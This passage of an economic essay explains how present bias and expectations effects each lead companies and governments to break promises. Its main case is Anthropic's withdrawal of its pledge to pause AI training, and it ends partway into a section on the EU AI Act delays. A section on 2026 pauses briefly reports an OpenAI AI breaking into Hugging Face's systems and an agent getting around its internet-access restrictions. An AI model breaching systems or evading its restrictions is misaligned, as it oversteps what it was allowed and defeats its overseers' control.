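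u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here δ is the ordinary discount factor. The new factor, β, lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies all values except those in the present. If β is 1, the formula is exponential discounting. If β is lower, a delay from today to the next period multiplies values by βδ, while each further period multiplies them by δ alone. A plan can then fail because β stops reducing the values in a future period once that period becomes the present.

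Suppose a company loses 6 when it pauses and gains 10 one period later. Let δ be 1, so that present bias is the only source of discounting.

| When the company judges the pause | Value if β = 0.5 | Value if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| On the day | 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 | 10 − 6 = 4 |

In advance, the present-biased company halves both the cost and the benefit of the pause, so the pause looks worthwhile. On the day, it halves only the benefit, so it refuses to pause, even though the cost and benefit are exactly what it expected. Without the bias, the company values the pause at 4 on both dates and carries it out.

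If a pause costs *C* and brings a benefit *B* one period later, the company plans it when δB is greater than *C* but carries it out only when βδB is greater than *C*. In the example, the company breaks its promise when the cost is between 5 and 10. It carries out a pause that costs less than 5 and never promises one that costs more than 10. The cost of 100 that felt like 130 in the earlier example corresponds to a β of about 0.77.

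After refusing, the company still wants to pause next period, which is worth 2 by the same calculation. It can sincerely announce a new date and refuse again when the date arrives. It may do this even if it would rather pause today than never. With a benefit of 14, a pause today would be worth 0.5 × 14 − 6 = 1, but a pause next period would be worth 0.5 × (14 − 6) = 4. A company that expects to act next period will therefore wait, and it may make the same choice every period.

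A company that understands its own bias will not believe the new date either. It would pay up to 2 in advance to make the pause binding. It could also agree to an immediate fine for failing to pause. Any fine above 1 would be enough, and the company would never have to pay it. But *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) points out that American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract clause that punishes a breach instead of compensating for a loss. An outsider who lost nothing when the company failed to pause could not collect the fine.

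### From Strotz to Laibson

The idea entered economics through Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). Strotz argued that a person who plans his spending over many years, and is free to reconsider, will generally not follow the plan even if his wishes and means turn out as he expected. The exception, which Strotz called the harmony case, is a person who discounts all future dates at a constant rate.

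Strotz distinguished two reasons for giving a future date more or less weight. A man may look forward to drinking champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday, and that reason is as strong in March as in August. He may also care more about the date as it comes closer. Only this second weight changes as time passes, so only it can make him change his plan.

Strotz's article opens with Odysseus asking to be tied up, a story Volcker later used to describe his monetary policy. A person who foresees changing his mind can bind himself by removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. Otherwise, he can choose the best of the plans he will actually follow, which Strotz called "consistent planning." Strotz thought people would bind themselves more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities. Because they are not, they also give something up to keep their options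 open.

*On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968) introduced the formula with β to model generations, each of which cares about those that follow but gives extra weight to itself. Laibson applied the formula to conflict within one person and called it "quasi-hyperbolic." Psychologists had found that animals and people discount roughly along a hyperbola, steeply over short delays and gently over long ones, and the formula imitates this shape. In Laibson's illustration, with β at 0.6 and δ at 0.99, an outcome loses about 41 percent of its value in the first period of delay and 1 percent in each later one.

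According to the essay *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, most behavioral economists use Laibson's formula largely because it keeps the math manageable. A β of 0.5 is therefore a convenient way to describe present bias, and no one has measured it in an AI company.

The two explanations of broken promises share part of this history. Kydland and Prescott credit Phelps and Pollak with the equilibrium concept they use for policies with no final period. Kydland and Prescott's consistent policy is close to Strotz's consistent planning, except that a series of decision-makers carries it out instead of one person.

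The decision-makers in the two models conflict for different reasons. In Phelps and Pollak's model, the generations want different things, whereas Kydland and Prescott's policymakers share one objective. With a low enough β, a government could abandon its plan even if the plan had no effect on what people did beforehand.

Disagreement between earlier and later decision-makers is not enough to show present bias. Brendon and Ellison (2015), in *Time-Consistent Institutional Design*, describe the same kind of disagreement in problems like Kydland and Prescott's, where policymakers at different dates prefer different promises.

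### Can a government be present-biased?

A government or company might act as though it wanted immediate pleasure, even though it has no such desire. The simplest reason would be that a single leader makes the decision and is personally reluctant to face the downsides.

Elections can have a similar effect on leaders with perfect self-control. Suppose each government counts costs and benefits during its own term in full and those in later terms at half their value. It will promise a pause in the next term because it values that pause at 2, but the next government will refuse because the pause is then worth −1. The two governments can disagree even if they belong to the same party and have the same priorities, because each favors its own time in office, as each generation favors itself in Phelps and Pollak's model.

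A group can also act as if it were present-biased when none of its members is. Jackson and Yariv (2011) show this in *Collective Dynamic Choice* with two people, Constantine and Patience. For each period of delay, Constantine multiplies values by 0.5 and Patience by 0.8. Because these rates stay the same, neither person would reverse a decision alone. Suppose they run a company together and decide by adding up their valuations, and a pause would cost each of them 10 and bring each of them 15 a year later.

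| Date of the pause | Constantine's valuation | Patience's valuation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | −2.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Next year | −1.25 | 1.6 | 0.35 |

Constantine opposes the pause at both dates, and Patience favors it at both. But Constantine discounts the future more heavily, so his objection shrinks faster than Patience's support as the pause moves further away. Together they approve a pause for next year. When next year comes, the top row of the table applies, and they cancel it.

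Jackson and Yariv prove that a group's choices are present-biased whenever it adds up its members' valuations using fixed weights and gives positive weight to at least two members with different discount factors. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's discounting is exactly hyperbolic. As delays grow longer, the group becomes about as patient as its most patient member.

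A more extreme board reproduces the earlier example exactly. Suppose five of its ten members care only about the current period and the other five count all periods equally. On the day of a pause that brings a loss of 6 immediately and a gain of 10 later, the first five value it at −6 and the others at 4, for an average of −1. In advance, the first five value it at 0 and the others at 4, for an average of 2. These averages are the same as the values for one person with a β of 0.5.

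Agreeing on a compromise discount factor doesn't solve the group's problem, because the group can then reject a plan that every member wants. Jackson and Yariv consider one member who cares only about this year and another who counts every year equally. Suppose the group adopts a factor of 0.5, and someone proposes a plan that adds 1 this year, takes away 6 next year and adds 6 the year after. Both members would gain 1, but the group would calculate 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5 and reject the plan. Jackson and Yariv's theorem extends this to every way of combining preferences into a single measure of value. If the measure always ranks one plan above another when every member prefers it, and ranks plans the same way however far ahead they lie, it must use one member's discount factor and give no weight to anyone with a different one.

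The result of a yes-or-no vote on the pause doesn't change over time, because Constantine votes no and Patience votes yes whatever the date. Jackson and Yariv find that majority voting avoids this kind of reversal but can cycle when there are several plans. A majority may prefer the second plan to the first, the third to the second and the first to the third, so the outcome depends on the order of the votes. A legislature or board is therefore more likely to act as if present-biased when its members bargain, or when a leader tries to balance how strongly each of them feels, than when they vote.

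In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv looked for the same pattern in people who choose for others. Sixty participants made a series of choices between two sets of payments to a group of three. Jackson and Yariv assigned discount factors to the members and used them to calculate each member's payment. In one pair of choices, two members had factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received the same amount in every case.

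| Choice | Payments from the earlier option | Payments from the later option |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 105 and 105 | 32 and 144 |
| Both options delayed by one period | 21 and 95 | 6 and 130 |

The earlier option gives the larger total in the original choice, but the later option does after the delay. More than a third of the participants switched from the earlier option to the later one. Across all such pairs, three-quarters of the participants were present-biased and only one was time consistent. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total, while the others also disliked unequal payments.

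The delays existed only in the calculation of the payments, so the participants had no reason to be impatient themselves. The pattern came from weighing other people's interests. But they made all their choices in a single session, so the experiment shows only that people choose differently when both options are further away. It doesn't show that they abandon a decision when its date arrives.

This gap matters because Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that claims like Jackson and Yariv's confuse two properties. A group whose preferences depend on the calendar may rank two outcomes differently when both are further away, yet never change its mind about a particular pair of dates. When the pause fell due, Constantine and Patience could keep using last year's weights, counting his objection at 0.5 and her approval at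 0.8. The total would still be 0.35, and they would go ahead.

Millner and Heal think it is often wrong, both ethically and as a description, to assume that a group starts afresh at every date. In this example, though, keeping the old weights would give Patience more influence every year. A board whose members have equal standing at each meeting, or a parliament that voters elect every few years, probably does start afresh. For such bodies, Jackson and Yariv's result remains a plausible reason to expect reversals.

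### Five tests

Companies and governments can be present-biased, or act as if they were, so knowing who made a promise is not enough to tell which explanation applies. The circumstances of the promise are better evidence.

| Question | Under the expectations account | Under the present-bias account | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the promise have a purpose apart from its effect on others? | Not necessarily | Yes | A threat can be useful even if carrying it out does only harm. A present-biased actor plans something because it seems worth doing. |
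| When does the reversal come? | After others have made choices that they cannot cheaply undo | When the cost falls due | Early choices secure part of the benefit whatever happens next. Present bias gives a cost extra weight only once it is immediate. |
| Does the actor promise the same act again for a later date? | Only if it still has someone to influence | Yes, and it means it | For a present-biased actor, the act still looks worthwhile at a distance. |
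| Would the reversal happen with no audience? | No | Yes | Without an audience, no part of the benefit can arrive early. |
| On the day, does the actor think that reversing is right? | Yes, by the standards it used when it made the promise | Not by its usual standards | The expectations account leaves the actor's aims unchanged. Present bias changes its weights for a time. |

The purpose of a promise is often the easiest thing to check, because the promiser usually explains it. In the earlier example of a threat to pause AI, pausing laboratories that lacked safeguards gave the public a payoff of 2 instead of 4. A government would never plan such a pause for its own sake, so present bias alone could not explain why it made the threat and then backed down. A company that planned to pause to secure its own models had a reason that did not depend on anyone else.

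If a company withdraws its promise long before the pause could fall due, that can be strong evidence against present bias. In the formula, when δ is 1, a pause three periods away is worth as much as a pause one period away, so present bias gives the company no reason to withdraw until it faces an immediate cost. It may face one early if it must already spend money or turn down business to prepare. Under the expectations account, the company may want to withdraw as soon as others have acted, although it has less reason to hurry if nothing is yet due.

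A new promise made after a broken one can fit either explanation. A government that seizes savings this year will promise to spare next year's, because it wants people to save again. This fits the expectations account, since the promise is meant to influence new decisions. Present bias is the better explanation when the actor postpones the same pause and there is no one left whose behavior the new date could change.

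An investigator can't observe what a company would have done if nobody else had heard its promise, but can compare its public promises with its private ones. If the company regularly misses safety deadlines that it never published, it evidently doesn't need outside reactions to break its word. The comparison is imperfect, because employees who know about an internal deadline may have joined the company or stayed because of it.

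The actor's judgment on the day is the hardest evidence to interpret. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* offers a definition of impulsiveness that fits the test, in which a person temporarily prefers an option that is "poorer by her usual standards," with no new information about its value. Roos applied a similar standard in complaining about the Federal Reserve's committee. But Strotz thought it rational for a man to drop yesterday's plan once his weights have shifted, so a present-biased executive may sincerely defend the reversal. Her statements about such a reversal beforehand and a year later are better guides than her explanation at the time.

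Regret is also a poor test for present bias in groups. Patience and Constantine's company reverses its decision to pause even though Patience still wants the pause and Constantine never did, so an investigator who interviewed them would find nobody who had given in to temptation.

A promiser's attempt to bind itself does little to tell the two explanations apart, because it would fear a reversal under either one. Not trying proves little as well. Ericson and Laibson (2018) note that people can favor the present without being inconsistent over time and without wanting to commit themselves. Strotz's point about keeping options open gives another reason why a present-biased company might avoid commitment.

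### When both causes operate

Present bias and other people's early reactions can together lead a company to break a promise it would keep under either one alone. Suppose again that a pause costs 6 and has a total benefit of 10. Suppose also that other people's early reactions have already delivered 3 of that benefit by the day of the pause, and that the company has a mild present bias, with a β of 0.8.

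| Benefit already received | β | Value of pausing on the day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 − 6 = 1 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5.6 − 6 = −0.4 |

The company refuses only in the last case. It would not have reversed without both an audience and the bias. Asking only whether it would have reversed without an audience is therefore misleading, because the answer is no, which seems to favor the expectations account.

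We can no longer use the promise's purpose to tell the explanations apart, because this promise was meant both to influence others and to achieve something by itself. Timing doesn't help either if the burden of keeping the promise arrives just after other people have committed themselves. A fixed starting date for a law tends to produce this timing, since firms finish preparing, or fail to, shortly before the government has to enforce it.

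The other two tests are still partly useful. In the last row of the table, a pause in the next period would still be worth 0.8 × (7 − 6) = 0.8, so the company would sincerely promise it again. This shows that the remaining benefit still exceeds the cost, and that early reactions alone did not lead the company to break its promise. If those reactions had already delivered 5, the remaining benefit would be only 5, against a cost of 6, and the company would not want the pause at any later date, whatever its β. Similarly, if the company calmly judges that pausing is still right in general, early reactions alone have not removed the case for it. But neither a new promise nor regret can rule out that those reactions contributed.

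All five tests also assume that nothing else has changed. A patient company would value its pause at −1 on the day if the cost turned out to be 11 instead of 6, or if rivals' refusal to pause cut the benefit from 10 to 5. Present bias with a β of 0.5 gave the same value, and so would early reactions that had already delivered 5 of the benefit. An investigator therefore has to compare the promise and the reversal with information and rivals' behavior held fixed, or estimate what the company would have promised if it had known in advance what it later learned and how rivals would behave.

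Rivalry is harder to hold constant than information, because rivals may be part of a pledge's audience. If the pledge changed their behavior, treating that change as an outside pressure would remove one of the causes the tests are meant to find.

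## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

Anthropic's pledge is the best-documented promise to slow AI that a company has withdrawn. The company has published each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, along with its reasons for the main changes. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite that removed the pledge, has also explained at length why he wanted to drop it.

### How the pause was meant to work

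Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods. It would test again every three months to catch later improvements. It designed the tests to give warning while a model was still some way short of the dangerous level. If a test gave warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, the company would stop training and investigate. It could resume if it decided that the test had been too cautious and wrote a new one. Otherwise, it would wait until the safeguards were in place.

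Anthropic itself would therefore decide whether it had to pause. It had also left the highest danger levels undefined, because nobody had yet built systems that dangerous. But it took the possibility of a pause seriously enough to promise to manage its finances so that it could afford one.

The policy made almost no allowance for competition. Even its exception for extreme emergencies required Anthropic to consult governments. In a note, Anthropic ruled out measuring its models' risk against that of other companies' models, so dangerous models from competitors would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. The reason it gave was that such comparisons could start a "race to the bottom."

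Anthropic wanted other developers to adopt similar policies. When it announced its own, Anthropic (2023) said it hoped for a "race to the top" in which competition would push laboratories to solve safety problems, and it offered the document as inspiration to policymakers and other companies. About six weeks later, it told the British government that wanting all leading developers to adopt such policies had "motivated" the publication. It also called the commitments its current best guess and said it expected to revise them.

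### Two years of revisions

| Version | Date | Main change affecting the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Promises a pause, with an exception for extreme emergencies |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Widens the exception to cover rivals that pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold and splits the one for automated AI research in two |
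| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrows the security standard for the third safety level |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Removes the pledge |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | States that the company remains free to pause |

The second version followed a review in which Anthropic found that it had broken some of its own rules in small ways, such as by finishing one round of tests three days late. The company concluded that it needed more flexibility and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic said that if it lowered its safeguards under the wider exception for rivals, it would put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate.

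In May 2025, Anthropic applied the third level's safeguards to its newest models for the first time. That month it also changed a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as technically skilled employees. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the pledge, describing the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company said it believed the required safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning, although it had not yet specified those for the fourth level.

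### What replaced the pledge

In the third version of its policy, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised to keep its existing safeguards, but moved the most demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, to its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of these recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

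In an appendix, Anthropic also makes promises that depend on competitors. It will aim to follow the industry recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals had weaker ones, but now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

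The company also began to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and, every three to six months, Risk Reports. The roadmap lists goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as binding. In the reports, it has to explain why it thinks the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that higher levels would need. Anthropic cited a report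 by RAND, an American research organization, which found that security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the safeguards for higher levels so loosely that it could easily meet them. It rejected this option because doing so would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

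Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could force the company to pause. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which would have put it behind its rivals. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception for rivals, but this would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little to the existing risk, even when that was untrue. Or it could have dropped the pledge and explained why, which they consider the best option. Their initial reaction was negative, and they still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

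A company that can decide whether the condition for a pause has been met can raise the standard of proof as the pause gets closer. This is a less visible form of time inconsistency, because the company does not have to break its promise openly. Two weeks before dropping the pledge, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the first threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment depended on more subjective judgments than it would have liked. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure inside the company to find that models fell short of the higher thresholds, although he does not think it made any unreasonable decisions.

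### Karnofsky's case against binding commitments

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and started pushing for the rewrite a month later. His main argument is that a binding commitment helps only if its author can foresee what will be right, because otherwise it makes it harder to do the right thing later. Because AI changes quickly, he has very little confidence that anyone can specify in advance when a company should pause alone.

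He also thinks that unreasonable commitments do harm before they fall due. Employees who consider a requirement pointless will satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. Safety staff spend their time on compliance instead of the most useful work, and colleagues come to resent safety measures in general. The third level of the old policy required strong protection against people who try to trick a model into helping them make biological or chemical weapons. This was difficult but possible, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved it without something like the policy. The higher levels seemed to require protection against states, probably within a couple of years. He saw no way to provide this without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing development almost as much. Staff could either gamble on projects that would probably fail or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline would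 not come soon.

He also thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little. Some competitors would treat it as an opportunity, and without clear evidence of danger the company would appear to be raising a false alarm. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but he does not want the company to have promised it.

Karnofsky objects to people treating the policy as a mast to which Anthropic had tied itself, the image that Strotz and Volcker both used. He says the company always had the right to revise the policy, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In a passage that Williams and Freund quote, he calls the abandoned promises "implied unilateral commitments." The 2023 policy was more direct, and its list of initial commitments includes the words "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level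 outstrips" the security measures in place.

Karnofsky's argument has the same weakness as any general defense of discretion. It compares a badly chosen commitment with a wise decision made later. He considers how others would react to a pause, but gives less attention to what they might do beforehand if they were sure one would come, which was Kydland and Prescott's main concern.

### Did anyone rely on the pledge?

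Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic had made its pledge look more binding than it was. Many people seem to have overestimated how binding it was, and the company did not correct them. The complaint is strongest for people who acted on the pledge, for instance by taking a job at Anthropic or by campaigning less hard for a law. They cannot get back the time they spent, and Anthropic keeps whatever it gained from their decisions.

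In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to the policy to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting the tests. A reader could reasonably have expected the details to change and the pledge to remain, even if the policy always allowed for changes, as a defender of the company could argue.

Evidence that employees relied on the pause pledge is indirect. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down about that practice, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This shows how a promise can influence both employees and rivals before it has to be kept, but he does not name the pause pledge as one of these practices.

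Not everyone believed the pledge. Williams and Freund say they worried less about its removal partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. The pledge could still have affected what some people did, just as a government's threat could affect the laboratories that half believed it.

According to Nolan in *Fortune*, several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, and some objected that the company had brought the industry closer to AI that improves itself. That is a different complaint from saying they had relied on a promise to pause.

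### A promise with an audience

Anthropic meant its pledge both to improve its own safety work and to influence others. Looking back in 2026, it listed four ways it had hoped the policy would work. Making safeguards a condition of launching a model would push the company to develop them faster, and other companies would adopt similar policies. Anthropic also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade those companies and governments to act, and that governments would eventually help with safeguards that no company could provide alone.

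Other companies did respond, and some also built filters to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union began requiring leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic could keep these gains after dropping its own pledge, at least for a while, because the laws it inspired would remain in force. Rivals can change their policies more easily, and Williams and Freund fear that some will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to do so.

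So far, the case fits the expectations account well. But the account also requires that others acted because they expected Anthropic to pause. If they would have done the same without the pledge, Anthropic gained nothing from them by making it, and so had no such benefit to keep without pausing.

Karnofsky's account of his aims suggests that the promise to pause had little influence on how others responded. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that laws might later require, and build agreement about the risks. He argues that none of this required unbreakable commitments, because a company would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own standard, and lawmakers could copy a practice whether or not its inventor would always follow it. Lawmakers did copy the requirement to publish a framework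 into the new laws, but not the promise to pause, which gives his argument some support.

Anthropic's own statements in 2023 suggest otherwise. It told the British government that the pause was perhaps the policy's most notable feature, apparently expecting this part to impress its readers. Karnofsky was not working there at the time, so his account is better evidence of what he and METR wanted than of what the company wanted. His denial also does not rule out the expectations account, which, unlike present bias, can explain why someone would promise to do something they never wanted to do for its own sake.

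### A withdrawal before the cost fell due

The timing counts against simple present bias as the explanation, because the losses from a pause were still too distant for that bias to magnify. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the first research threshold, Anthropic would have needed security measures that it already had and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. A pause would have become likely only at the next research threshold or at the one for advanced weapons. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching these thresholds within two years.

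Present bias could have led Anthropic to avoid the work of preparing, some of which was already due. The change of May 2025 suggests present bias more strongly, because Anthropic narrowed a security standard in the same month that it first had to meet it. But the company may have learned only then what the standard would require in practice. Karnofsky recalls that employees disagreed about whether the standard was ever meant to stop sophisticated insiders.

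The expectations account also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic withdrew its pledge early. Until the company has to pause, keeping the pledge takes little sacrifice and can keep influencing others. Barro's uncommitted policymaker keeps his promise for most of his term for this reason. A company that cared only about its influence on others should have waited too, especially since the federal government, perhaps its most important audience, had not yet done what the company hoped.

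An example with invented numbers shows when such a company might withdraw its pledge early. Suppose the pledge brings 3 units of benefit a year through its influence and does 1 unit of harm a year by distorting the company's decisions. Withdrawing it does 5 units of harm through lost trust.

| Situation | Withdraw now | Withdraw in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | −5 | 3 − 1 − 5 = −3 |
| Later withdrawal costs 8 in trust | −5 | 3 − 1 − 8 = −6 |
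| Influence falls to 0.5 | −5 | 0.5 − 1 − 5 = −5.5 |

In the basic case, the company waits to withdraw its pledge. It withdraws now if a later withdrawal would damage trust much more, or if the pledge no longer influences people enough to justify the yearly burden of keeping it.

Karnofsky's explanation contains all of these elements. He says that the old policy was distorting the company's work every day. He thought that abandoning the pledge at the last moment, which might come fairly soon, would send rivals a much worse signal than a considered revision. Anthropic had also found that it was not persuading governments with its thresholds. So the timing fits the expectations account only if we add drawbacks that Kydland and Prescott's argument does not include. Those drawbacks might have been enough to end the pledge even if nobody had responded to it.

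### No new date and no regret

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it was free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which leaves the decision entirely to its judgment at the time. A present-biased company would instead have replaced the pledge with a promise to pause later. By July 8, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, which still separated the industry recommendations from the company's own plans.

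Karnofsky enthusiastically supports the new policy and regrets how ambitious the old one was. He says he would have pushed for a much more modest policy in 2023 if he had known people would treat it as so hard to revise. He also shows no sign of having given in to a temptation he would normally resist. This counts against present bias, although a company's defense of its own decision is weak evidence. His regret does not fit the expectations account very well either. Under that account, the original promise was the best available plan, and a company that understood this would have been glad to have made it.

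Anthropic had also changed the standard by which it judged itself. In 2023, it refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. In 2026, it argued that society should care about the total risk from all developers, so a pause by a careful company could make the world less safe. If Anthropic's objective changed, Kydland and Prescott's argument doesn't explain all of the reversal. Alternatively, Anthropic may always have cared about the total risk and expressed that poorly in its first policy.

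The remaining test is whether the company would have dropped a pledge that nobody else knew about. It probably would have, if Karnofsky is right that the higher levels were unachievable and that preparing for them distorted its work, because a secret pledge would have had the same problems. A secret pledge would also have been easier to drop. He says the public one took a year of effort to change, so the audience may have made it last longer.

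### Rivalry and learning

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge, that it could not reasonably pause while others went ahead, does not fully explain the decision. The policy had included an exception for this situation since October 2024, and Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that the situation "has not yet arisen." It could have kept the pledge and waited to see whether it needed the exception.

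Karnofsky had considered this and thought it defensible. He decided against it because employees would have had to work from two incompatible plans, and because he doubted that using the exception would alarm anyone. Rivals might instead conclude that a company could drop such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He therefore acted in 2026 more to avoid using the exception later than because rivals had forced Anthropic to act.

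Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but add that a company facing it should press for rules that bind everyone. They thought Anthropic's efforts fell short of what its own reasoning required. Amodei's proposals for legislation in November 2026 partly meet that criticism.

Learning explains more, though not everything Anthropic attributes to it. The company seems not to have foreseen how long its test results would remain ambiguous, and that ambiguity undermined its plan to use a threshold as proof of danger. With that knowledge, it would probably have written a different policy in 2023. The difficulty of protecting models from states was less of a surprise. Karnofsky says he already thought such protection was unachievable if powerful AI came soon, and expected companies to work something out in that case. He also says the prospects for regulation had looked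 poor for some time.

He was surprised, though, by how seriously people took the commitments. He had thought of the policy as a first draft, but employees and outsiders treated it as a promise. He saw this as a flaw in how the policy worked, but a company's promise can change what others do only if they take it seriously. Anthropic got some of the benefits of looking committed without having decided that it was, and the disagreement over the third version is largely about who should bear the consequences of that ambiguity.

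### Pauses that nobody had promised

Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their work, but neither cited an earlier pledge to pause as the reason. OpenAI acted after a series of incidents. In July, it announced that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, according to Axios, it said it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its newest models for release. The Press Trust of India reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns that its researchers had raised.

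UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Anthropic delayed training, halted general releases, postponed full internal use of a new frontier model, and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Nolan reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

Anthropic's reason for delaying training closely resembles its old pledge. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore postponed the first stage of training from November to January. Anthropic slowed down even after withdrawing the pledge, but for weeks rather than the years Karnofsky feared the higher levels might require.

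The delay shows that a company without a binding rule can still give up some competitive ground for safety. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay may have hurt Anthropic's position less than it would have earlier in the year. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that OpenAI had recently slowed by about as much because of its own safety problems, and thought Anthropic might be less worried about Chinese competitors than before. If so, Anthropic delayed when there was less pressure from rivals, as we would expect from a company with discretion.

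Another commenter asked whether the delay was real, since the company might have just finished the first stage of training other models and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. A third replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Outsiders cannot easily tell, and Stokey describes the same difficulty for a central bank whose actions the public cannot observe.

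Investors did not appear to punish the company. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic had been publicly traded only since November 19, after a share sale that raised $81 billion. Its shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan reports. This is poor evidence that investors welcome slower development, because the price had fallen below the $83 offering price the week before, rumors about an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the weekend, and the same essay contained several other announcements. At most, the rise suggests that investors did not expect a delay of this length to cost much.

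Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable," though he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The company would therefore decide for itself when a longer pause is warranted. This discretion also limits how much the November delay could influence competitors through their expectations. Anthropic announced the delay only after it had begun, so a competitor deciding in October how fast to train its next model, or how much to spend on security, could not have taken it into account.

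## Why do governments postpone or drop their AI rules?

Kydland and Prescott wrote about governments, and several governments have gone back on promises about AI since 2024. The European Union has postponed part of its AI Act, Britain has not produced a promised law on the most powerful models, and Colorado has repealed an AI law before it took effect.

None of these governments had promised a general slowdown. The European and Colorado rules mostly concern how organizations use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and lending, and Britain never specified what it would require. But each government promised to impose a burden later and then reconsidered. A pause would be a far heavier burden, so a government would presumably find it even harder to carry out.

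| Promise | Original starting date | What changed | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | Postponed in July 2026 | Due December 2, 2027 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI embedded in products | August 2, 2027 | Postponed in July 2026 | Due August 2, 2028 |
| British law on the most powerful models | None | Left out of the government's program in May 2026 | No bill |
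| Colorado's AI Act | February 2026 | Postponed to June 30, 2026, then repealed | Lighter law due January 1, 2027 |

The delay for embedded systems is one year from the date that originally applied to them, or two years from the AI Act's general starting date.

### Europe's unfinished standards

The high-risk duties require firms to manage data properly, document their systems, provide for human oversight and make the systems robust. Because these requirements are broad, firms rely on harmonized standards, which set out in technical detail how to comply. A firm that follows the standards can presume it meets the law. European standards organizations, not the European Commission (the EU's executive), write the standards, and in 2025 the work was running late.

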